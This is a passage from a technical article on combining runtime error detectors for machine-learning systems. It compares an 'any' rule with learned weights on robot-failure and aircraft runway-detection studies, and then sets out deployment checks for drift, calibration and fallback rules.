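|---|---|---|---|
| Close box, erratic movement | 99%, 6% | 77%, 9% | 100%, 13% |
| Close box, no progress | 65%, 3% | 88%, 11% | 96%, 14% |
| Cover object | 12%, 7% | 85%, 7% | 88%, 11% |
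| Push chair, real robot | 80%, 10% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 10% |

The lowest detection rate in any test was 12% for STAC, 77% for video and 88% for the "any" rule. This is good evidence for using the "any" rule when a team doesn't know how its robot will fail. Weights fitted to erratic failures would have favoured STAC, which missed almost every failure in the cloth task.

However, false alarms also accumulate, and here the combined rate was nearly the sum of the two detectors' separate rates. On erratic failures, adding the video detector to STAC caught one more failure in a hundred but more than doubled the false alarm rate, so overall accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. Agia and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest studying more sophisticated ways to combine the detectors.

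A fixed rule also can't discount a weak detector. In the cloth task, GPT-4o raised an alarm on 95% of successful runs, so the "any" rule would have been useless with it. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that task instead. Taking the highest of QUORUM's five scores as the risk had the same weakness. Accuracy on the faces fell to 72%, mainly because Nonescape alone flagged 396 of the 1,000 photographs. The AUROC was still 0.963, so a stricter threshold would have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

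A team without labelled errors can still find a detector that raises too many false alarms, because this requires only correct outputs. The team can then remove the detector or tighten its threshold. But it needs labelled errors to recognise a detector that rarely raises an alarm and is rarely right when it does.

### Three monitors for landing aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested the "any" rule with three monitors of a neural network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The position monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the range for a normal approach. The image monitor rejects images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges. The internal monitor checks whether values inside the network are within ranges typical of correct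 detections.

The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images. The published figures are shares of all images, and the last two columns show them converted into rates.

| Monitors | Errors caught, share of all images | Correct images rejected, share of all images | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 4.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 20% |
| Image | 4.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19% |
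| Internal | 4.0% | 6.6% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 48% | 39% |

The three monitors together caught 9.7 errors per hundred images, while their separate counts add up to 12.7. Pairs of monitors came closer to their sums, at 85% to 88%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the types of monitor complement each other. However, if monitors with these detection rates missed errors independently, the three would catch 51% of errors, slightly more than the actual 48%. Combined counts close to the sum therefore don't show that each monitor specialises in different errors.

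Availability drops severely because the system rejects 41% of all images, yet the error rate among those it accepts falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The internal monitor alone lowers the error rate to 18.1% while rejecting 11% of images. The position and image monitors flag errors hardly more often than correct images, but the "any" rule rejects every image that either of them flags.

A second experiment, which added blur, fog, noise and other disturbances to the images, supports the opposite side of the argument. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The image monitor rejected all of them, but the internal monitor caught only 6% of the errors.

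Weights learned from the undisturbed images would have failed on the noisy ones. If the flags are independent given the truth, the rates in the table imply a log-odds weight of 1.0 for a flag from the internal monitor and 0.1 for one from the image monitor. With those weights, a noisy image flagged only by the image monitor would get a risk of 0.19. Discounting the image monitor makes sense on ordinary images but is dangerous on noisy ones, so neither learned weights nor the "any" rule is adequate alone.

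### Checks during deployment

A team can find many of these failures without new labels. It can run every detector on a fixed set of saved outputs, including known errors, at start-up and at regular intervals. An inverted detector will rank the errors below the correct outputs. Singh and colleagues run a simpler test of this kind, in which AIDE is given a dummy input and moved to another processor if the result is invalid.

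In live use, the team should count missing scores and long runs of identical scores. If a judge normally rates 70% of answers as correct and the answers are unrelated, the probability of 50 "correct" ratings in a row is about two in 100 million, so a stuck detector is a much more likely explanation.

The limit on how far a detector's mean score can shift needs to depend on the detector's weight. A shift of δ standard deviations in a score with weight w changes the log-odds by wδ. To keep the change in the odds to about 20%, wδ has to stay below roughly 0.2. A detector with a weight of 0.5 can therefore shift by 0.4 standard deviations, but one with a weight of 3 can shift by only 0.07. The mean of 1,000 independent scores has a standard error of 0.03 standard deviations, so checking the stricter limit reliably takes several thousand outputs.

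Checking A and B separately would miss a change in their correlation, so the team should compare the correlation of each pair of detectors with its value in training. The team can also track the variance of the meta-model's log-odds, which would have risen from about 1.6 to 7 in the example with opposite weights. Like VIF, both checks mostly reflect correct outputs when errors are rare.

To check calibration, the team labels a fresh random sample and compares the number of errors with the sum of the risk scores. If 1,000 outputs have an average risk of 0.02, the meta-model predicts 20 errors, with a standard deviation of at most 4.4. Finding 35 would show that the risks are too low. The team then fits the intercept and slope of the earlier recalibration formula. A slope near 1 suggests that a new intercept is enough, while a much lower slope suggests that the weights are out of date. Reviewers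 should also read outputs that have a low risk but a very high score from one detector, since these may be errors of a new kind.

The fallback rule has to be ready before a detector fails. In the running example, the team can fit a second meta-model to A and C and switch to it when B fails. If C fails, A and B still work, but both depend on the answering model, so under a rule like QUORUM's they count as one source and the answers go to review. If there are too many answers to review, the team can average the scores from A and B and apply a threshold it has already tested on labelled outputs.

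The team can also keep a strict "any" rule alongside the meta-model. This rule sends an output to review whenever a single detector's score exceeds a level that only 0.1% of correct outputs reach, regardless of the combined risk. With three detectors, this adds at most 0.3 percentage points to the false alarm rate. It also lets a detector such as D, whose learned weight is near zero, flag errors that the training labels didn't contain.
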